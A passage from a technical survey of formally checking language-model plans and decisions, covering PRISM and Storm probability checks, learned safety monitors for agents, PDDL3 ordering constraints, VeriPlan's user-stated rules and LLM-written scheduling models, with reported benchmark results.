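*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific weakness in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about which actions are applicable and what they change, but neither helped much with questions about whether a fact can ever become true or which facts every successful plan must achieve along the way. If Claude Haiku 4.5 has the same weakness, this would help explain the PyPDDLEngine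 result, because the simulator supplies the applicable actions but doesn't show whether the goal is still reachable.

There is less recent evidence on whether language models can check plans. In the older experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them. Huang and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning do help with questions about validating plans. But the models they tested correctly judged whether a proposed answer was valid only 50% of the time on average. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models contained useful information that their answers didn't reflect. Corrêa and colleagues tested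 frontier models on writing plans but not on checking them.

An external validator is useful even when a language model can plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems with ordinary names, and a validator can tell whether a plan is valid in a single pass through it. These problems are all deterministic, and any valid plan counts as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues describe optimal, temporal and numeric planning as open challenges for language models.

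## Have language-model decisions been checked against probabilistic models?

Since 2025, several research groups have calculated probabilities for the decisions of language models, usually with PRISM or Storm. They don't all measure the same thing, because chance enters such a system in two places. The same action can have different outcomes in the world; for example, a trip may or may not puncture a tyre. The language model can also give different responses to the same prompt, because it normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution.

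Write π(a | s) for the probability that the language model chooses action *a* in state s. The two kinds of chance combine into one Markov chain:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′)

Suppose a language model drives the car in the tyre example. It changes a flat tyre whenever it can, and it takes the long road in nine runs out of ten and the short road in the other. Its success probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. All the failures happen on the short road, so always taking the long road would prevent them, even with the same tyres. If a checker fixes the model's random seed, the model takes the same road every time, and the checker calculates a success probability of either 1 or 0.25, depending on the seed.

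### Asking the language model what to do in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, model only the world's chance. They fix the random seed, so the language model gives one action for each state and is therefore an ordinary policy. Their program turns an MDP into a Markov chain as follows:

1. Describe the current state in a prompt and ask the language model for an action.
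2. Convert the answer into an action of the MDP. If the answer isn't a valid action, use a default one.
3. Look up which states can follow that action, and with what probabilities.
4. Repeat these steps for each new state until there are no new ones.
5. Give the resulting chain to Storm, which calculates the probability of a PCTL property.

The program queries the language model only about states that the model's choices can lead to, so the chain can be much smaller than the MDP.

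Gross and colleagues tested five small open language models that run on an ordinary computer. In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into any of four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The other tasks were to keep a taxi from running out of fuel and to trade shares without going bankrupt. The table shows the probability of the bad outcome, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

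| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

An agent choosing directions at random on this lake would fall in with probability 0.986, so four of the five language models did little better than chance.

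Mistral's 0 is the best possible result for this property, which covers only falling into the water. However, its agent never reaches the frisbee. The chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, and the shortest path from the start to the frisbee passes through seven cells. The numbers fit an agent that always chooses "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge, where there are no holes. If the property were "dry until the frisbee", Mistral's probability would also be 0, which would be the worst possible result.

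In the taxi task, the prompt gave the taxi's position, its remaining fuel and the filling station's location, but didn't mention passengers. A probability of 0 therefore means only that the taxi didn't run out of fuel. Two of DeepSeek's answers in this task were invalid, and the program replaced them with the default action, so DeepSeek's probability of 0 is partly due to that default.

Generating the language models' answers took nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake, while Llama took 13 seconds.

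The method applies only to a language model without memory. Each prompt describes only the current state, whereas most agents also see what they have already tried. To include that history, the modeller would have to add it to the state, and the number of states would grow quickly. The method also needs a PRISM model of the task, and its result holds for only one random seed. Gross and colleagues explain that they couldn't include the randomness in the language models' outputs because the software they used to run the models didn't give access to token probabilities. Their results are also for small models, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger ones now available.

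Storm's exact values can also be used to grade language models' answers. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, asked three language models questions about seven MDPs, including Frozen Lake. The questions included which action is best in a given state, how likely the agent is to reach the goal from there, and which of two states is safer. On questions chosen to be difficult, Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B scored 70% and Gemma 3 1B scored 43%, while random guessing scored 51%. The two hardest kinds of question were whether a group of states contains a dead end and which action is worst. These scores measure judgements about single states. Gross and Spieker point out that a model that can name the best action may still fail to reach the goal when it has to make all the decisions itself.

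### Rules that a language model writes once

Asking a language model about every state is slow, and the result applies to only one map. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), the language model instead writes a list of rules that can work on many maps. An ordinary program follows the finished list, so nothing is sampled from the language model while the agent is moving. PRISM calculates how chance in the world affects the outcome on each new map.

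Their main test is a grid world. An agent starts in the top left corner and must visit three goals in order. A move works with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. Some cells are blocked, and one obstacle moves along a fixed patrol path. There are three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Minimum probability |
|---|---|
| Reach each goal | 0.8 |
| Don't enter a goal before the earlier ones | 0.8 |
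| Avoid the moving obstacle on the way to each goal | 0.7 |

The obstacle threshold applies to each of the three stages separately. On its own, it guarantees only a 0.1 probability of a trip with no collision, because each stage may fail with probability 0.3.

A short rule list could look like this:

```
1. !wall & !obstacle & !early & !risky & closer -> any
2. !wall & !obstacle & !early                   -> any
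3. true                                         -> any
```

The program tests the conditions for each of the four possible moves. `closer` means the move brings the agent nearer to the next goal, `early` means it enters a goal out of turn, and `risky` means the agent could slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal. The program follows the first rule that allows at least one move. Here the agent makes a safe move towards the goal if there is one, and otherwise any move that doesn't immediately break one of the task's rules. Arya and colleagues wrote `closer`, `early` and `risky` by hand. The language model combines these features into rules. Their conditions may contain no numbers except 0 and 1, so the rules can't encode the coordinates of a particular map.

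A rule may allow several moves. PRISM removes the forbidden moves from the MDP and calculates the lowest probability that any choice among the remaining moves can give. If that probability meets the threshold, so does the probability for every other choice. Before the agent uses a list, the system fixes an order of preference, which leaves one move per state, and PRISM checks this final version with interval iteration. The system accepts the list only if the less favourable bound on each probability meets the threshold.

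### How a failed check improves the rules

If a list fails on one of the training maps, the language model receives the calculated probabilities and the states where the most probability is lost. One report contained this information, shown here in a simplified form:

```
Requirement:     avoid the obstacle before goal 1
Worst case:      0.187 (needs 0.7)
State:           agent at (0,1), obstacle at (1,2), next at (0,2)
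Deciding rule:   rule 3, which allows only "down"
Risk of "down":  collision with probability 0.15
```

If the agent tries to move down, it may slip to the right, into the cell that the obstacle is about to enter. The language model added `!risky` to the rule, so the rule now excludes such moves on every map. The feedback never includes the best move, because the model might then write a rule for that one state.

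The system runs six or eight of these conversations, each with up to seven rounds. It then tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or swapping two neighbouring rules, and keeps the edits that improve the results.

When the agent gets a new map, PRISM first checks the list the agent is already using. If that list fails, the system tries the others in its library, and if they all fail, it asks the language model for a new one. If the new list fails too, the system postpones the task, or PRISM computes a strategy for that map alone where its export function allows this. In one example, the current list had a 0.793 probability of reaching the second goal before the third, below the threshold of 0.8. A new list raised the probability to 0.822.

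### How often the rules passed

Arya and colleagues tested the lists on problems that the language models hadn't seen, most of them larger than the training problems. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each controller met every requirement. Each patterned grid follows one of three layouts, such as rooms joined by doors. The rover column covers two sets of problems, and one controller scored differently on each.

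| Controller | Random grids | Patterned grids | Pac-Man | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Rules by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9 | 68.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Rules by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1 | 94.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 60.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7 | 59.7 | 0 | 33.3 and 0 |
| Decision trees without the features | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

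Claude's rules passed on about 90% of the grids, compared with at most 77% for the other methods. Much of this success came from the features, which people wrote. On random grids, adding the features raised the decision trees' score from 1.2% to 57.7%, closing more than half of the gap to Claude's.

In Pac-Man, two ghosts move at random, and the probability of being caught must not exceed 0.56. The language models were shown games of 14 to 18 steps, and the test games had 50 and 100 steps. No controller met the limit in any game longer than 20 steps. The limit was very hard to meet, since even the best possible strategy for 50 steps has a probability of being caught only 0.009 below it. The language models' rules came closer to the limit than the other controllers did.

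In the rover problem, a program shares a Mars rover's communication and driving between two users and must never grant both at once. The controller must make this program fail with at least 95% of the highest possible probability. All three language models wrote rules that passed every time. The decision trees without the features also passed every time, because the best actions hardly change from one rover problem to the next.

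Checking a stored list on a grid took a median of 2.7 seconds. Computing a new strategy for the same grid with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a new list took a median of 808 seconds, longer than computing a strategy for one grid at every size timed, so a list saves time only if it is reused. The time saved makes up for the time spent writing the list after about nine 10 × 10 grids or three 14 × 14 grids. With three lists written for patterned grids and no further calls to a language model, the system handled about 85% of the grids in hand-picked sequences and 95% in random ones.

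On random grids, lists written with feedback from PRISM passed 91.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% when the language model started again without feedback and with the same limit on attempts. A single attempt with no further processing scored 76.2%. In the deterministic scheduling tasks described in the previous section, the critics' comments sometimes added little to repeated attempts. PRISM's feedback may have helped more because a probability shows how far a policy is from passing and where it loses the most, while a deterministic validator reports only the first broken rule.

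### Learning the probabilities from an agent's runs

Both methods start with a model of the world. If there isn't one, a program can watch the agent and estimate the probabilities from what happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that does this for household robots and self-driving cars.

An expert first chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state. The program counts how often the agent goes from one state to another. In one example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen at 184 steps. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of about 0.17. The program also adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible. If three transitions are possible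 from this state, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187 instead of 0.

While the agent works, PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For instance, if a robot about to leave the kitchen with the stove on has a 0.86 probability of staying safe and the threshold is 0.9, the monitor warns it.

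Wang and Wei tested the monitor on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini in control.

| Response to a low probability | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented almost all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warnings were a better compromise, reducing unsafe runs by 65% while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent verification, cites this result.

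The driving tests used conventional software without a language model, but they show that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms at 0.3, but it raised them on 75% of safe runs at 0.5 and on all safe runs at 0.7. The longest warning before an accident, almost 39 seconds, came at 0.7, where alarms did not distinguish safe runs from those that ended in an accident.

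The learned chain mixes the two kinds of chance. A step from "stove off" to "stove on" may reflect a decision by the language model or an event in the house, and the two are counted together. The coarse states add apparent randomness, because different situations can share the same few facts. This probably explains much of the variation, since Wang and Wei ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where a language model almost always picks the most likely token. The chain also describes the agent without a monitor, so it may no longer fit once warnings change the agent's behaviour.

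Thirty runs per task is also a small sample. For the household tasks, Wang and Wei calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Even with that many runs, the guarantee holds only if the chosen facts include everything relevant to what happens next. The experiment is evidence that the warnings help, but it doesn't show that a reported probability of 0.86 is accurate.

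*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a similar monitor that keeps learning while the agent runs. It records each tool the agent uses, updates an MDP and passes the updated MDP to Storm. In the paper's example, a software-repair agent that has formed a hypothesis about a bug searches the code with probability 0.75 and looks for similar function calls with probability 0.25. Storm can then estimate the probability of a successful repair, or the number of further steps, and the monitor can stop an agent that seems stuck in a loop. Koohestani built a working prototype but reports no measurements of how well its predictions match what agents do.

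The prototype's main query computes the *maximum* probability of success, which is the wrong number for predicting how this agent will do. Suppose searching the code leads to a repair with probability 0.6, and looking for similar calls with probability 0.2. The maximum is 0.6, because the best policy always searches. But the agent searches 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time, so its probability of success is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The monitor should use these observed frequencies as the policy.

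A monitor can also misread what it observes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, study security rules that depend on fallible detectors, such as one that looks for personal information. Suppose a leak happens only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of cases. The probability of a leak is 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same cases. Using rules in the logic language Datalog, Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate upper bounds on such probabilities that hold however the errors are related.

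### Checking the probabilities of the text itself

A probabilistic model can also leave out the world and represent only the language model's sampling. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain. Each state is the text so far, and each transition adds a token with the probability that the language model gives it. A separate program scores every text on a property such as its use of gendered words or its similarity to a protected passage, and Storm calculates the probability of reaching a given score.

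A language model can choose from thousands of tokens at each step, so the full chain would be very large. The program keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability α or a maximum number k, and combines the rest into a single end state. Given the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five further tokens, Mistral 7B produced a text with a male association with probability 0.0365 and one with a female association with probability 0.0030. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma 7B continued with text close to the original with probability 0.33, and Gemma 2B did so with probability 0.06.

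These numbers are exact only for the shortened chain. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the discarded two thirds could contain many more texts of either kind. Even shortened, the Mistral chain had over 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

The same token probabilities could supply the π(a | s) in the formula at the start of this section, although none of these texts is a plan. If a language model answers with a single word such as "up" or "down", its first few tokens determine the action. A checker could then include uncertainty from both the model and the environment in one chain. Neither of the two 2025 papers by Gross and colleagues does this.

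### What PPDDL or RDDL would add

All the studies above that use PRISM or Storm give the tool a Markov chain or an MDP in a format it reads directly. Studies that check a language model's plan against a PPDDL or RDDL model are hard to find, and there may be none. Most related work uses deterministic PDDL. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of language models that write planning models, lists PDDL among the most used notations.

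Some work combines language models with probabilistic planning for other purposes. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) presents a hybrid framework for task planning that draws on research on RDDL, the planner PROST and language models. In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025), the language model helps write the MDP and a model checker computes the strategy.

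With PPDDL, one domain file would cover many problems, whereas the PRISM model of the tyre example describes a single road. This would suit an experiment like the one by Arya and colleagues, which tests the same rules on dozens of maps. RDDL has the same advantage. *Transfer of Deep Reactive Policies for MDP Planning* (2018) uses RDDL to train a policy on some problems and transfer it to others from the same domain.

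PPDDL's action schemas would also make failures easier to explain. Because an inapplicable action is an error, a checker could count broken preconditions separately from dead ends reached through bad luck. A driver who tries to drive on a flat tyre has misunderstood the rules, whereas getting stranded on the short road takes only a poor choice of route and bad luck. In the taxi test, the default action hid this difference, although Gross and colleagues did count the invalid answers.

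The main difficulty is that a direct translation from PPDDL can have millions of states where a hand-written PRISM model has a few dozen, as with the long road with 20 stops. If a checker has to prompt a language model for an action in every state, each extra state requires another prompt, unless the checker can tell which states should get the same answer.

*Towards Plug'n Play Task-Level Autonomy for Robotics Using POMDPs and Generative Models* (2022) points out that RDDL has no loops, so a modeller can't describe a process that draws random values until some condition is met. Complex random processes may also need large and complicated networks of variables in RDDL, according to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025).

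A simulator such as pyRDDLGym avoids the translation, because the language model can choose each action as the simulation runs. But with ten decisions per run, the 18,400 runs needed for an error of 0.01 would take 184,000 calls to the language model. If the model has no memory and a fixed seed, the checker can call it once per state and reuse the stored answer, but it has to call the model at every decision if it is also meant to measure the model's own sampling.

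## Can language-model plans be checked for timing and order?

A PDDL goal describes only the final state, so a valid plan may do something unacceptable on the way there. PDDL3 lets a modeller add rules about the whole course of a plan. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, give the example of an agent that has to reach a red ball in a building with locked doors. Its problem file contains three rules, shown here with simplified names:

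```
(:constraints (and
  (always (locked green-door))
  (sometime (in-room agent room1))
  (sometime-after (in-room agent room1)
                  (in-room purple-box room3))))
```

The plan must follow three rules. The green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and the purple box must be in room 3 at that moment or later. The agent starts in room 1, so the second rule is satisfied immediately and the third applies from the start. Without the rules, the shortest plan goes through the green door and has 4 actions. The rules force the agent to take the box on a detour through a purple door and a blue door, which increases the shortest plan to 14 actions.

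### PDDL3 rules and linear temporal logic

In a deterministic model, a plan produces a single sequence of states, and each PDDL3 rule is a test of that sequence. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines the five rules below. The last column gives equivalent formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL).

| Rule | Requirement | LTL |
|---|---|---|
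| `(always p)` | p holds in every state | G p |
| `(sometime p)` | p holds in at least one state | F p |
| `(at-most-once p)` | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch | G (p → (p W G ¬p)) |
| `(sometime-before p q)` | if p ever holds, q held in an earlier state | ¬p W (q ∧ ¬p) |
| `(sometime-after p q)` | whenever p holds, q holds then or later | G (p → F q) |

In LTL, G means "always" and F means "eventually". "p W q" means that p holds until q does, or to the end if q never holds. An LTL formula is true or false of one run, whereas PCTL, described earlier, assigns probabilities to sets of possible runs. Computer scientists first used LTL for systems that run forever, but a plan ends, so "eventually" here means by the end of the plan.

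The definitions are easy to misread in places. Under `at-most-once`, an agent that stays in room 1 for ten steps has been there once. An agent that never enters room 1 satisfies the `sometime-after` rule wherever the box is. The `sometime-after` rule also allows q to hold at the same moment as p, while `sometime-before` requires q to hold earlier.

PDDL3 also has rules with clock times. For example, `(within 10 (inside box))` requires the box to be inside by time 10. LexiCon, the benchmark that contains the locked-door problem, uses only the five rules in the table.

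### Turning rules into preconditions

VAL can check a plan against PDDL3 rules directly. But LexiCon also needs the length of the shortest plan that obeys the rules, and it found no planner that could handle both PDDL3 rules and conditional effects. It therefore compiles each problem into an ordinary one without PDDL3 rules, and every valid plan for the new problem obeys the original rules.

The program first works out what must be true before an action for a fact f to be true after it:

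(the action makes f true) or (f is already true and the action doesn't make it false)

For the `unlock` action from the first section, which unlocks door `?d`, the fact `(locked green-door)` stays true only if it is true already and `?d` is a different door. The program adds this condition to the action:

```
:precondition (and (held ?k) (fits ?k ?d) (locked ?d)
                   (locked green-door)
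                   (not (= ?d green-door)))
```

Other rules need extra facts that record what has happened so far:

| Rule | Change to the actions | Change to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| `always p` | forbid any action after which p would be false | none |
| `sometime p` | record when p becomes true | p must be on record |
| `at-most-once p` | record when p becomes true, and forbid making it true a second time | none |
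| `sometime-before p q` | record when q becomes true, and forbid making p true before that | none |
| `sometime-after p q` | mark the rule as open when p holds without q, and as settled when q holds | the rule must be settled |

In the locked-door problem, the third rule starts out open, and dropping the purple box in room 3 settles it.

An ordinary validator can check a plan against the compiled problem, but its error messages are less informative. An attempt to unlock the green door now fails a precondition, just as an attempt with the wrong key would. A system that sends feedback to a language model would have to track which conditions came from rules.

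Older compilers ground every action first, which can make the compiled files very large. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the action schemas instead, which makes the files orders of magnitude shorter.

### More rules, fewer correct plans

LexiCon generates its problems automatically:

1. A planner called SymK finds the shortest plan for a problem without rules.
2. The generator builds a rule intended to make this plan invalid. "The green door is always locked" qualifies because the plan unlocks that door. A fact that is false at the start can't always hold, and one that is true throughout the plan would add no difficulty.
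3. The generator discards the rule if it conflicts with an earlier one or makes one of them redundant.
4. When there are enough rules, the program compiles them away and SymK solves the new problem.

Step 3 compares the rules in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three or more. SymK's new plan shows that the agent can obey all the rules at once, so there is no such conflict. It also gives the length of the shortest plan that obeys them all.

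Another program translates the problem into English with fixed templates, and a language model has to write the shortest valid plan. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested nine language-model configurations on five domains, with 30 problems for each number of rules. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan in Blocksworld.

| Number of rules | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
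| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

The other four reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) also did much worse as the number of rules increased. On most problems with ten rules, most of the models failed to find any valid plan, even a longer one. Models that didn't reason before answering usually failed with more than one rule.

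This decline may not be due to the rules alone, because each added rule also tends to lengthen the shortest plan. The invalid plans for the locked-door problem suggest that length matters. In o3's plan, the agent picks up the box without facing it, and in Claude's, it drops the box in front of a door, where there is no free space. Both errors violate ordinary preconditions. Only R1's plan, in which the agent never puts the box in room 3, failed because it broke a rule.

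The checker may also have misread some plans. If an action didn't follow the required format, the program replaced it with the valid action whose spelling was most similar, which might not have been the intended one. These replacements affected at most 3% of o3's plans in any reported group, but 96% of Claude's plans for Sokoban with ten rules.

Planners can handle problems with many rules. In *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), four compilers handled all 30 instances of a set of published PDDL3 problems, some with as many as 128 rules, within a three-minute limit for compilation and search combined. Those problems differ from LexiCon's, so the results aren't directly comparable.

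The language models in the LexiCon tests are now more than a year old. Corrêa and colleagues show that newer models are much better at planning without such rules, so they may also handle more rules. LexiCon can generate harder problems to show where their performance declines.

### Rules in the user's own words

A program wrote LexiCon's rules, but most people who want a plan can't write PDDL3 or LTL. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, describe a system that lets them state their rules in English. It uses GPT-4 for all the writing and translation:

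1. GPT-4 writes a plan for the user's request.
2. It extracts the rules from the request and assigns each one to a category, such as a fixed time or a required order. It then fills in an LTL template for that category and translates the result into PRISM's language.
3. It translates the rules back into English. The user confirms each one or asks for a new translation.
4. It translates the plan into PRISM's language too, and the model checker tests the plan against the rules.
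5. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 receives a report and tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

VeriPlan uses the model checker only to find broken rules, not to calculate probabilities.

In one test scenario, a counsellor has to escort three family members, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. P3 can't be alone with either of the others. The counsellor can take P3 first, return for P2, bring P3 back to the waiting room, take P4 across, and finally return for P3. One participant in the user study said that bringing someone back hadn't occurred to them until the system suggested it.

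A correct LTL rule for P2 and P3 would be G ¬(P2 and P3 are in the same room without the counsellor). The template that Lee and colleagues print for this scenario instead requires that P3 not be in the waiting room with P2 or P4 *until* everyone is in the waiting room. Everyone is there at the start, so the formula is true immediately and places no limits on the rest of the plan. A checker using it would accept a plan that leaves P2 and P3 alone together.

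Another template has the opposite problem and can reject valid plans. It expresses "don't brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed" as `G (¬brown U mix)`. The `G` applies the requirement at every step, including those after the mixing. If `mix` is true only while someone is mixing, the formula rejects a plan in which the cook mixes first and browns afterwards. The formula would be correct without the `G`.

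The user might not notice either mistake, because the system shows an English sentence instead of the formula. GPT-4 writes that sentence, and it may describe what the user wanted even when the formula doesn't.

Users can also use a slider to set how strict each rule is. At 100%, a violation makes the plan invalid. The checker is less likely to test a less strict rule on a given run, and a plan that breaks it can still pass. Four of the 12 participants found it unclear what a particular percentage did. PDDL3's soft constraints are more predictable, since breaking one lowers the plan's quality by a stated amount.

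### What the user study measured

The 12 participants each worked on two scenarios with four versions of the system and rated each version on seven-point scales. The table shows p-values comparing the full system with each reduced version. "n.s." means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Version | Quality of the plans | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sliders | n.s. | 0.047 | n.s. |
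| Without rule translation and confirmation | 0.0011 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Language model alone | 0.0013 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The full system had the higher rating in every significant comparison. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly.

The second row is the most informative, because that version still had a model checker. Five participants gave up on it after at most two attempts. They knew the system had misunderstood their rules but couldn't correct the mistakes, so a checker that tested the wrong rules was of little use to them.

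These are opinions about the plans, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many plans were correct. The study therefore shows that people valued being able to confirm and change the rules, but it doesn't show that VeriPlan produces better plans.

### When the language model also writes the model

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, a case study from JPMorgan, did measure correctness. Their system starts with a description of a planning problem and a proposed plan, both in ordinary language. The language model translates them into a state graph, known as a Kripke structure, in which each state has a label that lists the facts true there. The translation has four parts:

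- each fact becomes a true-or-false variable;
- the starting situation sets the initial values;
- each action changes some variables if its preconditions hold;
- a counter called `stage` makes the actions happen in the order of the plan.

The goal becomes the LTL formula F(goal), and a model checker called NuSMV decides whether the plan satisfies it.

The test problems came from PlanBench, and the task was to decide whether each plan was valid. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly, without a formal model. "No verdict" means that errors in the language model's output prevented the check from running. The accuracy column excludes those cases, and the last column counts them as failures.

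| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Correct verdicts, all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 80.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The model checker made both language models less accurate, and GPT-5 took about three times as long with it. Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still worthwhile because a direct judgement comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies only to the state graph, which may not match the plan. The researchers found cases in which the model GPT-5 produced passed the check but didn't fully reflect the original plan.

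The translation method also differs from PDDL's definition of a valid plan. In the locked-house example from the first section, consider the plan "unlock, take the key, unlock". Its first action is impossible, so a PDDL validator rejects the plan. In the state graph, an action whose precondition fails changes nothing, so the second "unlock" opens the door and F(goal) is true. F(goal) would also be true for a plan that unlocks the door and then locks it again, since the goal was true at some point. A better property would require every precondition to hold at its stage and the goal to hold at the end.

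In the test, 99.4% of the plans that GPT-5 and NuSMV accepted were valid. They more often made the mistake of rejecting valid plans, recognising only 93.3% of them.

GPT-5's score without the model checker is recent evidence that a frontier language model can check plans, at least on this benchmark. PlanBench has been public since 2023, so GPT-5 may have seen similar problems in training. The formal approach loses accuracy here because the language model has to write a new formal model for every plan. The result therefore isn't evidence against validators such as VAL, which need no translation when a correct PDDL model already exists.

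### Writing schedules in PDDL2.1

The rules so far concern the order of events. When actions take time and overlap, a language model can describe the problem, including its timing, and leave another program to work out the schedule. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of scheduling up to 100 actions with fixed durations. Some actions have to wait for others, and the rest can overlap. A schedule counts as correct only if it obeys every requirement and finishes as early as possible.

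| What the language model writes | What computes the schedule | Correct, average | Correct, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule itself | the language model | 39% | 5% |
| A PDDL2.1 model | the planner OPTIC | 5% | 0% |
| A list of scheduling constraints | the solver CP-SAT | 94% | 83% |

The tests used GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These models wrote PDDL2.1 files that looked reasonable, and 99% of the files had the right number of actions. But 94% were missing at least one dependency between actions, and 99.5% had an incomplete goal.

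The reason is that PDDL2.1 spreads a simple requirement over several places. Suppose step 4 has to wait for step 2. For CP-SAT, this is a single constraint:

start₄ ≥ start₂ + duration₂

In PDDL2.1, step 2 needs an effect that marks it as done, and step 4 needs a condition that refers to the mark:

```
(:durative-action step2
  :parameters ()
  :duration   (= ?duration 10)
  :condition  (and)
  :effect     (at end (done-2)))

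(:durative-action step4
  :parameters ()
  :duration   (= ?duration 6)
  :condition  (at start (done-2))
  :effect     (at end (done-4)))
```

The goal must also list every required step. If the language model omits `(done-4)` from the goal, OPTIC can return a schedule without step 4. VAL would accept this schedule because it would check the schedule against the same incomplete goal. Zhang and colleagues could detect the error only because they had the correct requirements for comparison.

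In another test, the language models listed only the actions, durations and dependencies, and an ordinary program converted the list into PDDL2.1. This raised the share of correct schedules from 0.1% to 79.3%, so most of the difficulty was in writing PDDL2.1 rather than in understanding the task. Even with a perfect list, the PDDL2.1 route reached only 83.9%, while CP-SAT solved every problem.

CP-SAT also did better on a set of kitchen tasks with limited equipment and several agents, solving 98.8% of them. When the requirements changed during execution, its score fell to 46.1%, because the language model had to rewrite the whole specification after each change. Zhang and colleagues then left the actions that had already started unchanged and asked the model to update only the constraints that the change affected, which raised the score to 84.5%.

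Another way to avoid durative actions is to represent time within ordinary PDDL. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) prompts a language model to define time steps as objects in a fixed order. For example, `(next t4 t5)` could mean that step 5 follows step 4. A classical planner can then handle the schedule, although shorter steps require more objects.

### Leaving the durative actions to people

In *BiPOP*, the two-armed robot system described earlier, people wrote the durative actions once, and GPT-4.1 defines only the problem for each task. It writes Python code that builds the problem with the Unified Planning library, rather than writing PDDL directly. If the code crashes or the planner finds no plan, GPT-4.1 receives an error message and tries again.

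The table shows the percentage of successful runs in simulation, with 100 runs per task. The step-by-step version of GPT-4.1 received feedback after every action.

| Method | Serving fruit | Serving water | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BiPOP* with GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| o3 alone | 98 | 87 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 alone, step by step | 100 | 45 | 36 |
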